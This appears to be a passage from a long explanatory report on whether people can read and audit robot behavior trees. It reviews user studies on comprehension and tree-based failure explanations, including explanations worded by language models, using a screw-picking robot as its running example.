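If "Help requested?" returns Success, the fallback stops there and the robot waits. This tree is larger by every count but much easier to understand. A reader still has to find out what clears the flag, since that happens outside the tree.

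Hidden connections of this kind also occur in commercial robots. *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees* (Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues, 2023) studies trees from Magazino, a German company whose robots pick items from warehouse shelves. One node might estimate an object's position and another, far away in the tree, might use the estimate. If an unusual series of failures makes the robot skip the first node, the second has no data and the robot has to stop. According to the paper, such bugs often reach deployed robots and can go unnoticed for days or weeks, because they tend to occur in rarely used recovery branches.

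Iovino and colleagues discourage blackboard variables because they make otherwise independent branches depend on one another. Programmers still have good reasons to use them. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) found that 18% of the open-source robot trees it sampled reused a subtree in several places, usually by writing new values to the blackboard before each use. The robot's behavior in such a subtree depends on the values another node last wrote.

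A reader who overlooks a decorator can get a tree's meaning backwards. In one safety-inspection robot that Ghzouli and colleagues describe, the node that fetches the next location returns Failure when none are left, and a decorator called an inverter turns this into Success because the tour is complete.

Leaving decorators out can make a tree even harder to read. Decorators made up 19% of the inner nodes in trees written with BehaviorTree.CPP, which has a graphical editor, but only 6% in trees written with PyTrees, which had none. Ghzouli and colleagues think the PyTrees programmers found it easier to write the same logic in ordinary Python, so that parts of the model "leak" into the code. Two robots could therefore behave identically even though only one of their trees shows the retry limit, because the other robot's limit is in the code inside a leaf.

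Large, deep trees are also harder to read. Ghzouli and colleagues define a tree's size as its number of nodes, excluding the root, and its depth as the number of lines from the root to the deepest node. The screw robot's original tree has size 5 and depth 2. Most of the open-source trees in the 2022 sample were also shallow and moderate in size, but the larger selection of Magazino's trees had an average depth of 10.22, with 2.7 children per inner node. To know whether the tick will reach a leaf at the bottom of such a tree, a reader has to consider roughly eight subtrees to the left of the path from the root. Combining them is hard even if each is clear by itself.

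Software can handle large trees better than people can. Köckemann and colleagues use a program to search for a series of successes and failures that would leave a node without the data it needs. For each dependency, the program first replaces every irrelevant subtree with a single node. The check took less than a second in almost all cases, even on random trees with thousands of nodes. An auditor could use such a tool on a tree too large to read, but she would also need a list of which nodes produce and use each piece of data, which the drawing alone doesn't provide.

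### Trees that no person designed

Planning software and learning methods can also produce trees, and their size depends on the method. In Iovino and colleagues' comparison, a planner produced a 14-node tree for fetching one cube. They expect that genetic programming, which repeatedly alters candidate trees and keeps the better ones, would produce a 9-node tree from the same actions and conditions. The smaller tree isn't necessarily clearer. It checks whether the robot is already holding the cube before letting it drive there, and a reader has to work out that this check is meant to stop the robot from driving back and forth. The planner's method comes with a proof that the robot will reach its goal under certain conditions.

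Learned trees can also contain parts that do nothing. Two recent works address this problem in decision trees, which are simpler relatives of behavior trees that choose an action through yes-or-no questions. One of them, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), converts reinforcement-learned policies into decision trees. Some questions in those trees lead to the same action whatever the answer, which can happen because the conversion method doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. Removing these questions makes the tree smaller without changing any decision.

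*dtControl2+ε* (2026) trades some performance for a smaller tree. For each question that leads directly to two actions, its pruning algorithm calculates how much worse the controller would become if a single action replaced the question. It makes the replacement that loses the least performance, then repeats the process as long as the total loss stays within a chosen limit, ε. The simplified tree is a slightly different controller, so an auditor who reads it is examining the system in use only if the builder has installed it on the robot in place of the original.

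In a behavior tree with learned leaves, it can be hard to tell whether a node is redundant. Suppose a learning method produces a screw-picking tree with "Screw visible?" twice in a row before the grasp. The drawing looks the same whether or not the second check has any effect. If each check takes a new picture and the detector's errors are independent, requiring two Successes cuts false reports of a screw in an empty tray from 10% to 1%, but raises the share of screws the robot misses from 5% to nearly 10%. If both checks use the same picture, and the detector always gives the same answer for the same picture, the second check does nothing and an engineer can safely delete it.

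## What studies show about people's understanding of behavior trees

Measuring whether people understand a behavior tree requires data from readers, not just a count of its nodes. Researchers can ask readers to rate a tree's clarity or give them a task that has a right answer, and the two methods may give different results. Someone might rate the screw robot's tree five out of five for clarity and still think that the root returns Failure when the tray is empty, when it actually returns Success because the call for help succeeded. The rating would count as evidence that trees are readable, but the wrong answer would count as evidence that they aren't. Much of the evidence on behavior trees comes from ratings, or from people's success in building their own trees, which takes a different skill from reading someone else's.

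### What practitioners report

Engineers who use behavior trees tend to think that they help. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026), a preprint still under peer review, describes a study in which one of the researchers spent a day a week for three months with a team at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The team's robot arm picks items out of boxes to assemble kits. Its existing software combined a planner with state machines, and the team's safety expert found the planner's decisions hard to follow, which made risk assessments difficult. She found trees easier to understand than the old software but harder to start programming with. She also liked being able to add the requirements of operators and safety experts early, while looking at the tree. A colleague complained that even a short sequence with few options led to a "branching explosion".

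These are the impressions of two people who had one of the researchers helping them throughout. The comparison was also uneven, because the old software had little documentation and its graphical display no longer worked, while the new library came with a graphical editor. Some of the improvement may have come from having any graphical view of the task.

Ghzouli and colleagues then surveyed 34 people who had used behavior trees, 23 of them in industry. Of those who answered a question about communication within their projects, 57% said trees had improved it, 43% had noticed no difference, and nobody said it had become worse. One respondent found that less technical colleagues appreciated the diagrams, but another found that trees helped only in conversations with other developers. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a ROS forum, so people who had given up on trees were probably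 less likely to answer.

None of this tested whether anyone understood a tree correctly, but the survey does show how much a tree's readability depends on its designer. About 84% of respondents found it hard to decide how much detail to put in the tree and how much to leave in the code. For example, "grasp screw" could be one leaf, or a branch with separate actions for lining up the gripper, moving in, closing the fingers and lifting. Asked what influenced this choice, respondents most often mentioned keeping the tree simple and reusing nodes, and less often documentation and understandability. One respondent wrote that too much detail "tends to fragment and obfuscate". The designer may not have this choice with a learned grasp, because the network doesn't divide into steps that anyone could name and draw.

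### Newcomers with trees and state machines

Trees had less of an advantage in a controlled experiment. In *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (2025), Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues had end users specify robot tasks both as behavior trees, using the graphical editor Groot, and as state machines, using a comparable tool, FlexBE. Participants rated their comprehension of each above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and the difference was negligible. State machines scored slightly higher on overall usability.

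Participants rated their own comprehension. A score above three means they felt they understood the notation reasonably well, which they could have felt even while misreading it. Dragule and colleagues also measured the correctness of the finished missions, which was about the same for both notations and needed improvement in both. This tested participants against right answers, but only on missions they had written themselves.

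Each notation also came with its own software, so a confusing menu in Groot would have made behavior trees seem harder to use. In his thesis, *Programming Robots for Activities of Everyday Life*, Dragule (2026) concludes that both tools need better interfaces and tutorials, and that their users need basic training. The experiment therefore can't show whether one notation is inherently clearer. Its results are consistent with Iovino and colleagues' expectation that newcomers would find state machines more intuitive, and they don't support the idea that trees are clear enough to use without training.

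### Building a tree

In *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018), Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues analyzed the work of 35 students, most of them in computer science or engineering, who programmed a robot arm with CoSTAR, a system built around a behavior tree editor. After 15 minutes of training, the students had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks, such as moving two blocks across a table without knocking over an obstacle.

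The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four versions of CoSTAR. All four had the same tree editor and differed only in the operations students could use as leaves. The table gives the results for the second task, in which the obstacle stood close to the blocks, and the average score out of 100 on a usability questionnaire.

| Version | What the robot could do | Students who finished | Usability score |
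|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Move to positions the student had recorded | 6 of 9 | 73.8 |
| Motion Planning | Also plan paths around detected objects | 8 of 9 | 74.2 |
| Relative Motion | Move to positions relative to detected objects | 5 of 8 | 69.5 |
| SmartMove | Choose an object and a grasp that fit a description | 9 of 9 | 75.3 |

Paxton and colleagues conclude that behavior trees are a practical and effective way to define a robot program. That seems fair for technically trained people, but the study excluded three participants because they were non-technical novices. The average usability score of 73.4 also counts as good by the standards of earlier research.

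The students' understanding was more uneven than their scores suggested. Users of the Relative Motion version often couldn't predict what the robot would do or why, and one said that it "spazzed out". The paper describes the robot as predictable for the Motion Planning group in one passage and as unpredictable in another. Users of the Simple version, who had the same editor, found the robot predictable, so the difficulty can't have come from the tree notation alone and depended on what the leaves did when they ran. Relative Motion users still gave their version a usability score only a few points below the others, so the questionnaire results barely reflected the problem.

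Even students who succeeded could misunderstand their own programs. Everyone in the SmartMove group finished the first two tasks, but many wrongly believed that they had to teach the robot a new grasp for every block. One knew only that the program worked and couldn't work out why the robot had left a particular block behind.

The researchers later ran the students' trees in altered scenes. With extra obstacles on the table, SmartMove trees averaged 1.65 points and Motion Planning trees 0.43. When the objects had moved, some Relative Motion trees did very well and others very badly. The students had often been unsure which parts of what they taught the robot would carry over to a new situation, and an auditor has to answer much the same question about cases nobody has seen.

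The editor also affects how easily people can write behavior trees. *Evaluating Villanelle's Effectiveness for Autonomous Character Authoring* (Bacher, 2021) studied people writing trees for characters in interactive stories and games. Trees showed strong potential to be easy to learn, but inexperienced programmers struggled with the syntax of the text language. A second study with new participants found that an interface made of graphical blocks was more usable for them. These results are better evidence of how people express their own ideas in trees than of how they read other people's.

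### Why checking is harder

Suppose a student builds the screw robot's tree but forgets the "Screw held?" check. She puts a screw in the tray, the robot picks it up, and she considers the job done. But "Grasp screw" returns Success even if the fingers close on nothing. The sequence would then return Success too, the robot wouldn't ask for help, and the log would record a successful attempt. The student won't discover this unless a grasp fails while she is watching.

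A reviewer has to notice that a node is missing, and she can't tell why that matters unless someone has told her when "Grasp screw" returns Success.

A tree's author has other advantages over its reviewer. She knows what she wants the robot to do, can try the program and correct it, and can avoid sequences with memory if she doesn't understand them. The reviewer has to understand whatever the author used. She also has to think about situations where the tree might go wrong, while the author may stop at the first version that works. Somebody could therefore be good at building trees but poor at finding faults in them. Conversely, an experienced safety engineer might spot a missing check without knowing how to use the editor.

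### Tests of checking with logical rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested people's ability to check a robot's rules in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). The rules were formulas in signal temporal logic rather than behavior trees. Signal temporal logic is a language for stating what must be true of a system and when. A formula might require a robot to stay a meter away from every wall for the next ten seconds.

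The experiment had 62 participants, some of them trained in formal logic. Each saw 30 positions in a simple grid-based game of capture the flag, together with a specification that the blue team's plans had to obey. The specification was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win the game for blue. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could obey it, or that it allowed plans with which blue could lose. They had practice questions with feedback beforehand and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

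On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Most answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering the other plans the rules allowed. An auditor who did the same would tend to approve faulty systems.

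Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most knowledgeable participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The researchers also presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so drawing the rules as a tree didn't measurably help. Difficulty with symbols can't fully explain the participants' mistakes, since the English version had no symbols.

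Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable, or used a similar term. None of the papers tested this claim by having anyone other than its own authors interpret the resulting specifications.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether accuracy improves with active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. There was no significant difference between participants who had active learning, those who had it with feedback, and those who had neither, so the method doesn't explain why accuracy was higher than in 2023.

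Results with other notations are better, at least for easier questions. Siu and colleagues describe a study in which students taking a course on Z, another specification language, correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. In another study, people with experience of linear temporal logic judged whether a single recorded run satisfied a formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag participants, perhaps partly because they had more training and only two answers to choose from. Their task was also narrower. Checking one run against a formula resembles what an auditor does with an execution record, while checking every run the formula allows is closer to predicting what the system will do.

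*A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants* came closer still to an audit by testing whether 109 engineering students could understand programs and find gaps between them and their stated requirements. The programs used *behavioral programming*, a way of writing reactive systems as separate pieces that each describe one aspect of the behavior. Students who read the classical version generally gave more correct answers, and were more confident, than those who read an extended version with constructs for handling context. The extra constructs are meant to help programmers express more, so a change that makes a notation more useful to programmers can also make it harder to understand. Memory nodes and blackboards may have the same effect on behavior trees, but that would need its own test.

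### How far the results carry over to trees

The 45% figure shouldn't be applied to behavior trees. A temporal logic formula sets limits and lets the robot choose any plan within them, so the participants had to imagine many possible plans. A behavior tree prescribes what to do next. A reader can start at the root, assume a status for each leaf and follow the tick, which is probably easier. The participants were also new to the game, had little at stake, and didn't know how often its specifications were valid. Siu and colleagues don't claim that their results predict how well people would check real robots.

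Behavior trees have their own difficulties, though, such as hidden blackboard variables. Also, the opponents in the capture-the-flag game never moved, while a robot's surroundings can change between ticks.

The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over than the exact score, because it doesn't seem to depend on the notation. It also appeared in earlier experiments with Z, and Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalyzed the data on linear temporal logic. A reader of the screw robot's tree could easily make the same mistake by following only the path on which everything works and concluding that the tree is sound.

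Familiar words may make this worse. In the earlier experiments with Z, when a specification mentioned real-world things, trained computer scientists sometimes relied on informal assumptions about them, as they would in everyday language, instead of following the stated logic. Behavior trees consist largely of familiar words. Someone who reads "Screw visible?" may reason about whether a screw is visible, although the node returns only the detector's result. The experiments with Z can't show that readers of behavior trees make this mistake, but they are a good reason to test for it.

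### Testing people on learned leaves

None of these studies gave people a behavior tree with learned leaves and asked whether the system met a requirement. We can sketch an experiment that would, with the screw robot as the example.

The requirement might be that the robot picks up at least 90% of the screws in its tray. If every grasp works, a robot with the original detector, which finds 95% of screws, meets the requirement, but one with a worse detector that finds only 60% doesn't. Their trees are identical, so participants who see only the tree can't tell the two robots apart. They should therefore be able to answer "yes", "no" or "impossible to tell", and the last is the right answer for both robots. Other robots in the experiment would have faults in the tree itself, such as a missing "Screw held?" check, which participants could find if they also received a description of when each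 leaf returns Success.

The researchers could randomly assign participants to four kinds of evidence:

- the tree alone
- the tree and a set of execution records
- the tree, the records and test results for each learned leaf
- the records and the test results, with a plain list of components in place of the tree

Comparing the last two groups would show what the tree adds once people have evidence about the leaves. If both groups did equally well on faulty detectors but the group with the tree found more missing checks, the tree would help people find structural faults but make no difference for faulty detectors. The group with only the tree would show whether people recognize the limits of what they can learn from reading it. If many of them confidently answered "yes" for both detectors, the tree's clarity would be misleading them.

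Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of success because it depends on how many of the robots are faulty. Suppose a participant who has enough evidence to decide approves 80% of sound robots and 60% of faulty ones. If half the robots are faulty, she is right in 60% of cases. If only one in twenty is faulty, her accuracy rises to 78%, although she still approves 60% of the faulty robots. The researchers should report the error rates for sound and faulty robots separately, along with participants' confidence.

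Researchers could also vary the labels, showing half the participants "Screw visible?" and the other half "Detector reports screw", with everything else the same. If the second group more often answered that the tree alone didn't give enough information to answer the question, the small change in wording would have helped readers recognize what the tree doesn't show. The participants should include safety engineers who review robots professionally as well as people who build them, because in the capture-the-flag experiment even those who knew formal methods well may have had little practice in checking specifications by hand.

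## Explanations built from node names and execution records

A factory worker who finds a robot standing still might ask it what went wrong, but she probably won't open its behavior tree. A program can build an answer from the names of the tree's nodes and the record of which ones ran. Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, describe what they believe is the first work to do this. Their main example is a one-armed wheeled robot that assembles gearbox kits. It collects screws, gears and housing parts from different stations, puts them in a tray called a caddy, and delivers the full caddy to an inspection table.

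### Turning a tree into goals and steps

A tree that works well as a program can be a poor explanation. The branch for picking up a screw goes down to depth 8, and some of its nodes exist only because the notation requires them. One nameless sequence groups several steps because the retry decorator above it can have only one child. Han and colleagues therefore sort the nodes into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. The root is the goal, "build a gearbox kit". The subtrees directly below it are the subgoals, such as "go pick screw". The steps of that subgoal are moving to the screw station, detecting a screw and picking it up, and a step can contain smaller steps. The actions are the leaves, such as "lift torso" and "look at table".

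This outline leaves out all of the full tree's decorators and any inner node that has a child with the same name. In the screw branch, that removes the retries and two fallbacks. The outline is much easier to put into words, but it lacks the nodes that determine what the robot does after a failure, so questions about failures need a separate procedure that uses the full tree.

The program also has to track which node is running. Under the textbook's rules, a condition never returns Running, but Han and colleagues allow it because a physical robot's checks can take time. For example, a robot checking whether it can reach a screw may have to search for an arm movement that avoids every obstacle.

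### Questioning the screw robot

The inner nodes of the screw robot's tree have no names, and the program passes over nameless inner nodes. Suppose the engineer names both the fallback and the sequence "Pick up screw", since Han and colleagues also give a fallback and the sequence below it the same name. If someone asks questions while "Grasp screw" is running, the program produces these answers:

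| Question | Where the program looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The running node | I grasp screw. |
| Why are you doing this? | The nearest node above it that has a different name and isn't a decorator | I grasp screw in order to pick up screw. |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest subtree node above it (this tree has none) | Sorry. I don't have a subgoal. |
| What is your goal? | The root | My overall goal is to pick up screw. |
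| How do you achieve your goal? | The first node with a new name on each branch below the goal | I need to do 4 steps: Screw visible?, Grasp screw, Screw held?, Ask for help. |

Han and colleagues weren't concerned with grammar, but the last answer would mislead people even if it were grammatical. It presents "Ask for help" as a fourth step, when the robot does it only if one of the other three fails. The program lists branches without checking whether they belong to a sequence, whose children the robot carries out one after another, or to a fallback, whose children are alternatives. Because the search lists only nodes with names, the engineer could prevent this error by giving "Ask for help" no name, only the ID that registers it with the software. But the answer would then leave out the call for help.

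The program answers "Why are you doing this?" with a purpose, which it finds in a node higher in the tree. The answer does not take into account what has just happened. If the technician asked this while the robot was asking for help, the answer would be "I ask for help in order to pick up screw". That is a reasonable statement of purpose, but she probably wants to know why the robot needed help. The quality of the answer also depends heavily on how the designer named the nodes. In a simulated taxi task, one of the answers Han and colleagues print is "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger". It repeats itself because the action and the node above it have almost the same name.

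### Explaining failures

When someone asks "What went wrong?", the program searches upward from the running node for a fallback whose first child has failed or a retry decorator past its first attempt. It then searches below that node for a condition or action that returned Failure and puts its name into a sentence. While the kit robot is machining a gear, the answer might be "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed" (the chuck is the part of the machine that receives the gear). If the robot is retrying, the answer also includes the attempt number.

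Because the program uses the current state of the tree, its answer depends on when someone asks. The screw robot's technician, who arrives hours after the failure, would need a version that searches the saved execution record. If the detector had reported no screw during an attempt, that version would output "I could not pick up screw because Screw visible? failed".

This explanation matches the record, but "failed" has two possible meanings. A condition that returns Failure has usually worked as intended and found that something isn't the case, whereas in everyday speech a check that "failed" is one that went wrong. A technician who takes the explanation in the everyday sense will inspect the camera, while one who knows behavior trees may refill the tray, and the record doesn't show which of them is right.

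The program misses failures that no node reports. Han and colleagues mention that noisy depth measurements can make the kit robot confuse two gearbox parts of similar height and pick up the wrong one, and that the robot may not detect its mistake. If the search finds no failed node, the program answers "Nothing went wrong." The screw robot would give the same answer if its grasping policy had learned to pinch the edge of the tray, because every node would have returned Success.

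Unlike the screw robot's drawing, Han and colleagues' trees list each node's ports (the blackboard entries it reads and writes), so a reader can see connections between distant nodes. For example, "Detect screw" writes the screw's position and orientation, and a later node reads them to calculate a grasp.

The program uses these ports when someone gives the robot a new subgoal, such as "Can you insert large gear?" The branch that inserts the gear needs the chuck's position as input, so the program can't add that branch alone. It moves up the tree until it reaches a node whose leaves supply everything the branch reads, then adds the larger branch under that node, which includes detecting the chuck.

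The failure explanations don't use the ports, but an auditor could. If the arm reached for the wrong place, she could trace the position back from the grasp to the detector that wrote it. She would still have to find out whether the detector was wrong, but she would know which component to test.

### A taxi that avoids a toll

In the taxi task, the program had to explain an agent that had learned its behavior. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and drop them off, and it received a large reward for the delivery and a penalty for each toll. Han and colleagues trained it with value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each situation is until the best action in each is clear. They then partly automated the generation of a behavior tree from the trained taxi's moves by detecting when it switched from one kind of action to another.

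On the map they used, the taxi takes three extra steps to avoid a toll, because the penalty for one toll is larger than the penalty for three steps. If someone asks why it is moving right, the answer is "I move right in order to navigate to passenger", which would be just as true of a taxi that went through the toll. The taxi takes this route because of the toll, but the toll appears only in the reward, while the tree contains names such as "move right" and "pick up". Better templates wouldn't help, since the tree contains nothing about tolls for them to use.

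The question "Why this route and not the shorter one?" calls for a counterfactual explanation. Han and colleagues recognized that the detour might puzzle people, so they draw the taxi's tree next to a tree of the route the person expected and highlight the moves that differ. This shows exactly where the two routes diverge, but the person still has to find out the cost of tolls from another source.

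The group tested the program only on examples they worked through themselves. They write that it still needs a study with non-expert users, and that researchers don't yet know which causal questions people would ask a robot.

### Predicting the next action

People who work beside a robot also want to know what it is about to do. *What Will You Do Next?* (Barkouki, Chuang and Robinson, 2024) uses behavior trees to generate explanations at the "projection level". The term comes from research on situation awareness, which distinguishes between noticing what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next.

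The rules for sequences and fallbacks make such predictions fairly easy. While the screw robot is running "Grasp screw", the next leaf will be "Screw held?" if the grasp returns Success and "Ask for help" if it returns Failure. The prediction has two branches because the tree doesn't determine which status "Grasp screw" will return.

To predict which branch it will take, the robot needs data that the tree doesn't contain. With the numbers given earlier, "Screw visible?" returns Success in 865 of 1,000 attempts, including 10 in which the tray is actually empty. The forecast "Next I will grasp" would therefore be correct 86.5% of the time. That percentage would fall if the night shift let the tray run empty more often, even though the tree would be the same.

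Even a correct forecast might leave out what a bystander needs to know. The forecast "Next I will grasp screw" applies to each of the robot's eight grasps, but someone standing next to the tray may care more about which way the arm will swing.

### Nodes that monitor assumptions

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), again including Han, set out to improve on his earlier method. They point out that it can name the action a robot failed to complete but lacks the information to explain why. They too use the example of a robot that can't pick up a screw. If the screw is too far away, a coworker should move the container closer, but if the robot can't see the screw, she should check whether something is blocking its view. Without knowing the cause, she might give the wrong kind of help and lead to further failures.

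They solve this by adding nodes called assumption checkers, which monitor whether the robot's assumptions still hold. In the branch for detecting a screw, one checker monitors the head camera for as long as the branch runs. Another checks a requirement before an action starts, and four check results afterwards. If an assumption is false, the robot can retry the branch up to three times. The group inserted all the checkers by hand and hoped that a later version would use machine learning to match checkers to tasks.

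A false assumption often means that a later action will fail, so the robot can explain the problem before attempting that action. The group calls such a system proactive, whereas a reactive system has to wait until an action has failed.

The engineer could put a scale under the screw robot's tray and add a checker that reads it. If the scale shows an empty tray, the robot can announce, "The tray is empty so I will not be able to pick up screw." If the scale shows something in the tray and "Screw visible?" then returns Failure, the detector has probably missed a screw. If the scale were perfect and nothing but screws were ever in the tray, the engineer could separate the 135 Failures in 1,000 attempts into 90 empty trays and 45 misses.

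The scale helps because it doesn't depend on the detector. A checker that relied on the detector's output would be wrong in the same 45 cases, however clear its announcement. An auditor therefore needs to know what evidence a checker uses, and the checker's name in the tree may not show this.

### What people concluded from the explanations

LeMasurier and colleagues tested their system in an online experiment. They recruited 224 people, excluded 37 who failed attention checks, and dropped one more to reach their planned sample of 186. Most participants reported little experience with robots. They watched videos of a robot fetching a screw from a bin and placing it in a caddy, while an experimenter deliberately caused problems. In one video the bin was empty, in another the experimenter moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, and in a third the caddy was out of reach.

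The robot responded in one of three ways. In the base condition it said only "I could not complete my task." In the reactive condition it filled a template with the names of the failed subgoal and action, as in "I could not [pick screw] because I was not able to [detect screw]." In the proactive condition it gave the assumption checker's description of the problem, then named the subgoal it wouldn't be able to achieve.

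Each participant watched three videos, each showing a different failure with a different kind of explanation, paired at random. After each video, they chose the cause of the failure from a list. The experimenters had created the failures, so the answers could be marked right or wrong. This makes the study a better test of understanding than the comprehension ratings many studies of behavior trees rely on. The table shows how many people chose the right cause.

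| Failure | No explanation | Node names | Assumption checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24.19% | 37.70% | 63.49% |
| Screw bin moved | 59.38% | 57.14% | 72.88% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33.33% | 38.71% | 81.25% |

With the bin empty, node names increased the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points, but they increased one mistake far more. The share of participants who chose "The robot could not detect the screws that were in the screw bin" was 4.84% (3 of 62) without an explanation and 52.46% (32 of 61) with node names, which made it the most common answer in that group. Without an explanation, the most common answer was "Not Sure", at 25.81%, so the node names seem to have replaced much of the uncertainty with a wrong diagnosis.

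LeMasurier and colleagues write that people who made this mistake partially understood the failure. They correctly identified the step at which the robot stopped. But a worker who made the same mistake might check the camera and the lighting while the bin stayed empty, and an auditor might record a fault in a detector that had worked correctly.

Part of the problem may be the wording. "I was not able to detect screw" suggests that there was a screw to detect, and "I detected no screw" might have misled fewer people, though the experiment didn't test this. Even so, more neutral wording could at best have left people unsure whether the bin was empty, because the failed node alone doesn't show whether there was no screw or the detector missed one.

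The assumption checkers supplied the missing information, and most participants then got the cause right. Still, 26.98% thought the robot had missed screws that were there. They may have misheard or disbelieved the explanation, or relied on what they thought they saw in the video.

Node names made no significant difference when the experimenter moved the bin. Most people identified that failure even without an explanation, perhaps because they had watched it happen. When the caddy was out of reach, node names helped a little. The most common mistake, thinking that the robot couldn't detect the caddy, fell from 40% without an explanation to 24.19% with node names and 9.38% with assumption checkers. Node names can therefore either correct or create a false belief about detection, depending on which node failed and what it is called.

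Participants also rated each robot and its explanation on seven-point scales. LeMasurier and colleagues report these scores for all three failures together.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | No explanation | Node names | Assumption checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
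| "Helped me understand its failure" | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |

All the differences between columns are statistically significant. Across the three failures, about 39% of answers were correct without an explanation, 45% with node names and 73% with assumption checkers. Node names doubled the helpfulness rating but improved diagnosis by only about six percentage points. The ratings cover all the failures together, so they don't measure how confident people were when they wrongly blamed the detector. Still, designers can't take higher trust or a feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation worked.

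When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 participants chose the one from the assumption checkers, 49 chose the one with node names and 7 chose the bare announcement of failure. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive systems partly because people found them more intelligent and trustworthy, which could lead more workplaces to adopt them. An auditor has less reason to welcome extra trust. The speech module described earlier announces an empty tray whenever the detector finds no screw, even if one is there, and it might well score highly on all four scales.

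The proactive explanations contained more information and came earlier than the reactive ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Participants rated the timing of the proactive explanations 5.52 out of 7 for appropriateness, compared with 4.35 for the reactive ones. The extra information is the more likely reason for the better diagnoses, since an early explanation that doesn't give the cause would hardly help people identify it.

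A more important limit is that the same researchers chose both the assumptions to monitor and the failures to stage. If spilled glue held a screw to the bottom of the bin, a robot might have no checker for it, and the worker would again have only the name of the failed node.

LeMasurier and colleagues don't describe the robot's screw detection as learned, and the participants' mistake doesn't depend on whether it was. A learned detector would only make it harder to determine afterwards what went wrong.

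An explanation could also include more of the execution record than the failed node. Robb, Liu and Hastie showed online participants videos of inspection robots failing to complete their mission. Adding the mission's history to the explanation increased participants' trust and confidence and helped them keep an accurate picture of the robot, but only if the explanation also gave the context. A plain replay of the screw robot's log would provide history without much context.

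### Explanations worded by language models

Templates produce clumsy sentences because node names don't always fit the gaps, and one participant in the experiment would have preferred an explanation with better grammar to any of the three offered. A language model can rewrite the same material in natural English. *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024) combines trees with language models for this purpose. LeMasurier and colleagues announced that they would compare templates with generated explanations. *Templated vs. Generative*, by some of the same researchers, is listed under 2024 in awesome-robot-failure-management's *Human Factors*, a bibliography of research on people and failing robots.

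*GEN+C System Prompt* is a set of instructions for a language model that explains a robot's failures. The model receives the robot's behavior tree, the current subgoal and action, a likely reason for the failure from the assumption checks, an example explanation, and a picture from the robot's camera. It must reply in the first person, in fewer than 25 words, without technical terms or node names. The reply must give the reason, then "so", then the subgoal, and use details from the picture, such as the colors of objects. The model can also answer follow-up questions.

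For the screw robot, a template might produce "No screw detected so I will not be able to pick up screw." A language model with these instructions might produce "The gray tray in front of me is empty, so I can't pick up a screw." The second sentence is more pleasant to read and shows the technician where to look. But like the speech module, the language model turns a report about the detector into a claim about the tray, and that claim is false whenever the detector and the language model both miss a screw.

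The instructions make this kind of change more likely. The prompt describes the result of the assumption checks as a "likely reason", but the required format has no place for the word "likely". The ban on technical terms also makes it hard to mention the detector. A prompt written for an auditor instead of a coworker in a hurry would probably require the detector's result and allow a longer answer.

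A different problem is that the language model can use the picture to describe the scene correctly without explaining why the robot asked for help. Suppose the model recognizes a screw that the detector missed and produces "There's a silver screw at the left edge of the tray, but I couldn't pick it up." The technician would find that useful, and an auditor could treat it as a hint that the detector had made an error. But the robot asked for help because the detector returned Failure. The language model had no part in that decision and looked at the picture only afterwards.

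The prompt makes the two hard to separate because it requires the model to treat the picture as what the robot is seeing and forbids calling it an image. A listener would naturally assume that the same component described the tray and decided what to do about it. In the screw robot, two separate networks would do these jobs, and they can disagree.

The action in progress may not be the one at fault either. The prompt includes a warning that the failure may not have happened yet and that the failing action could come later in the tree. The model has to infer the connection between the current action and the failure, whereas a template copies the node's name from the record. A template's mistakes are also easier to trace, since the same record always produces the same sentence. To check a generated explanation, an auditor would need the model's inputs, including the picture and the original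 statuses, to see which parts of the sentence came from the record and which the model added.

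## Counterfactual explanations and what they must know about the leaves

When the screw robot calls the technician, she may want to know why it called her instead of picking up a screw. A program that reads node names and statuses can show her the purpose of the call or which node failed before it, but not what would have had to be different for the robot to manage alone. A counterfactual explanation does that, and *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how a program can generate one from a behavior tree.

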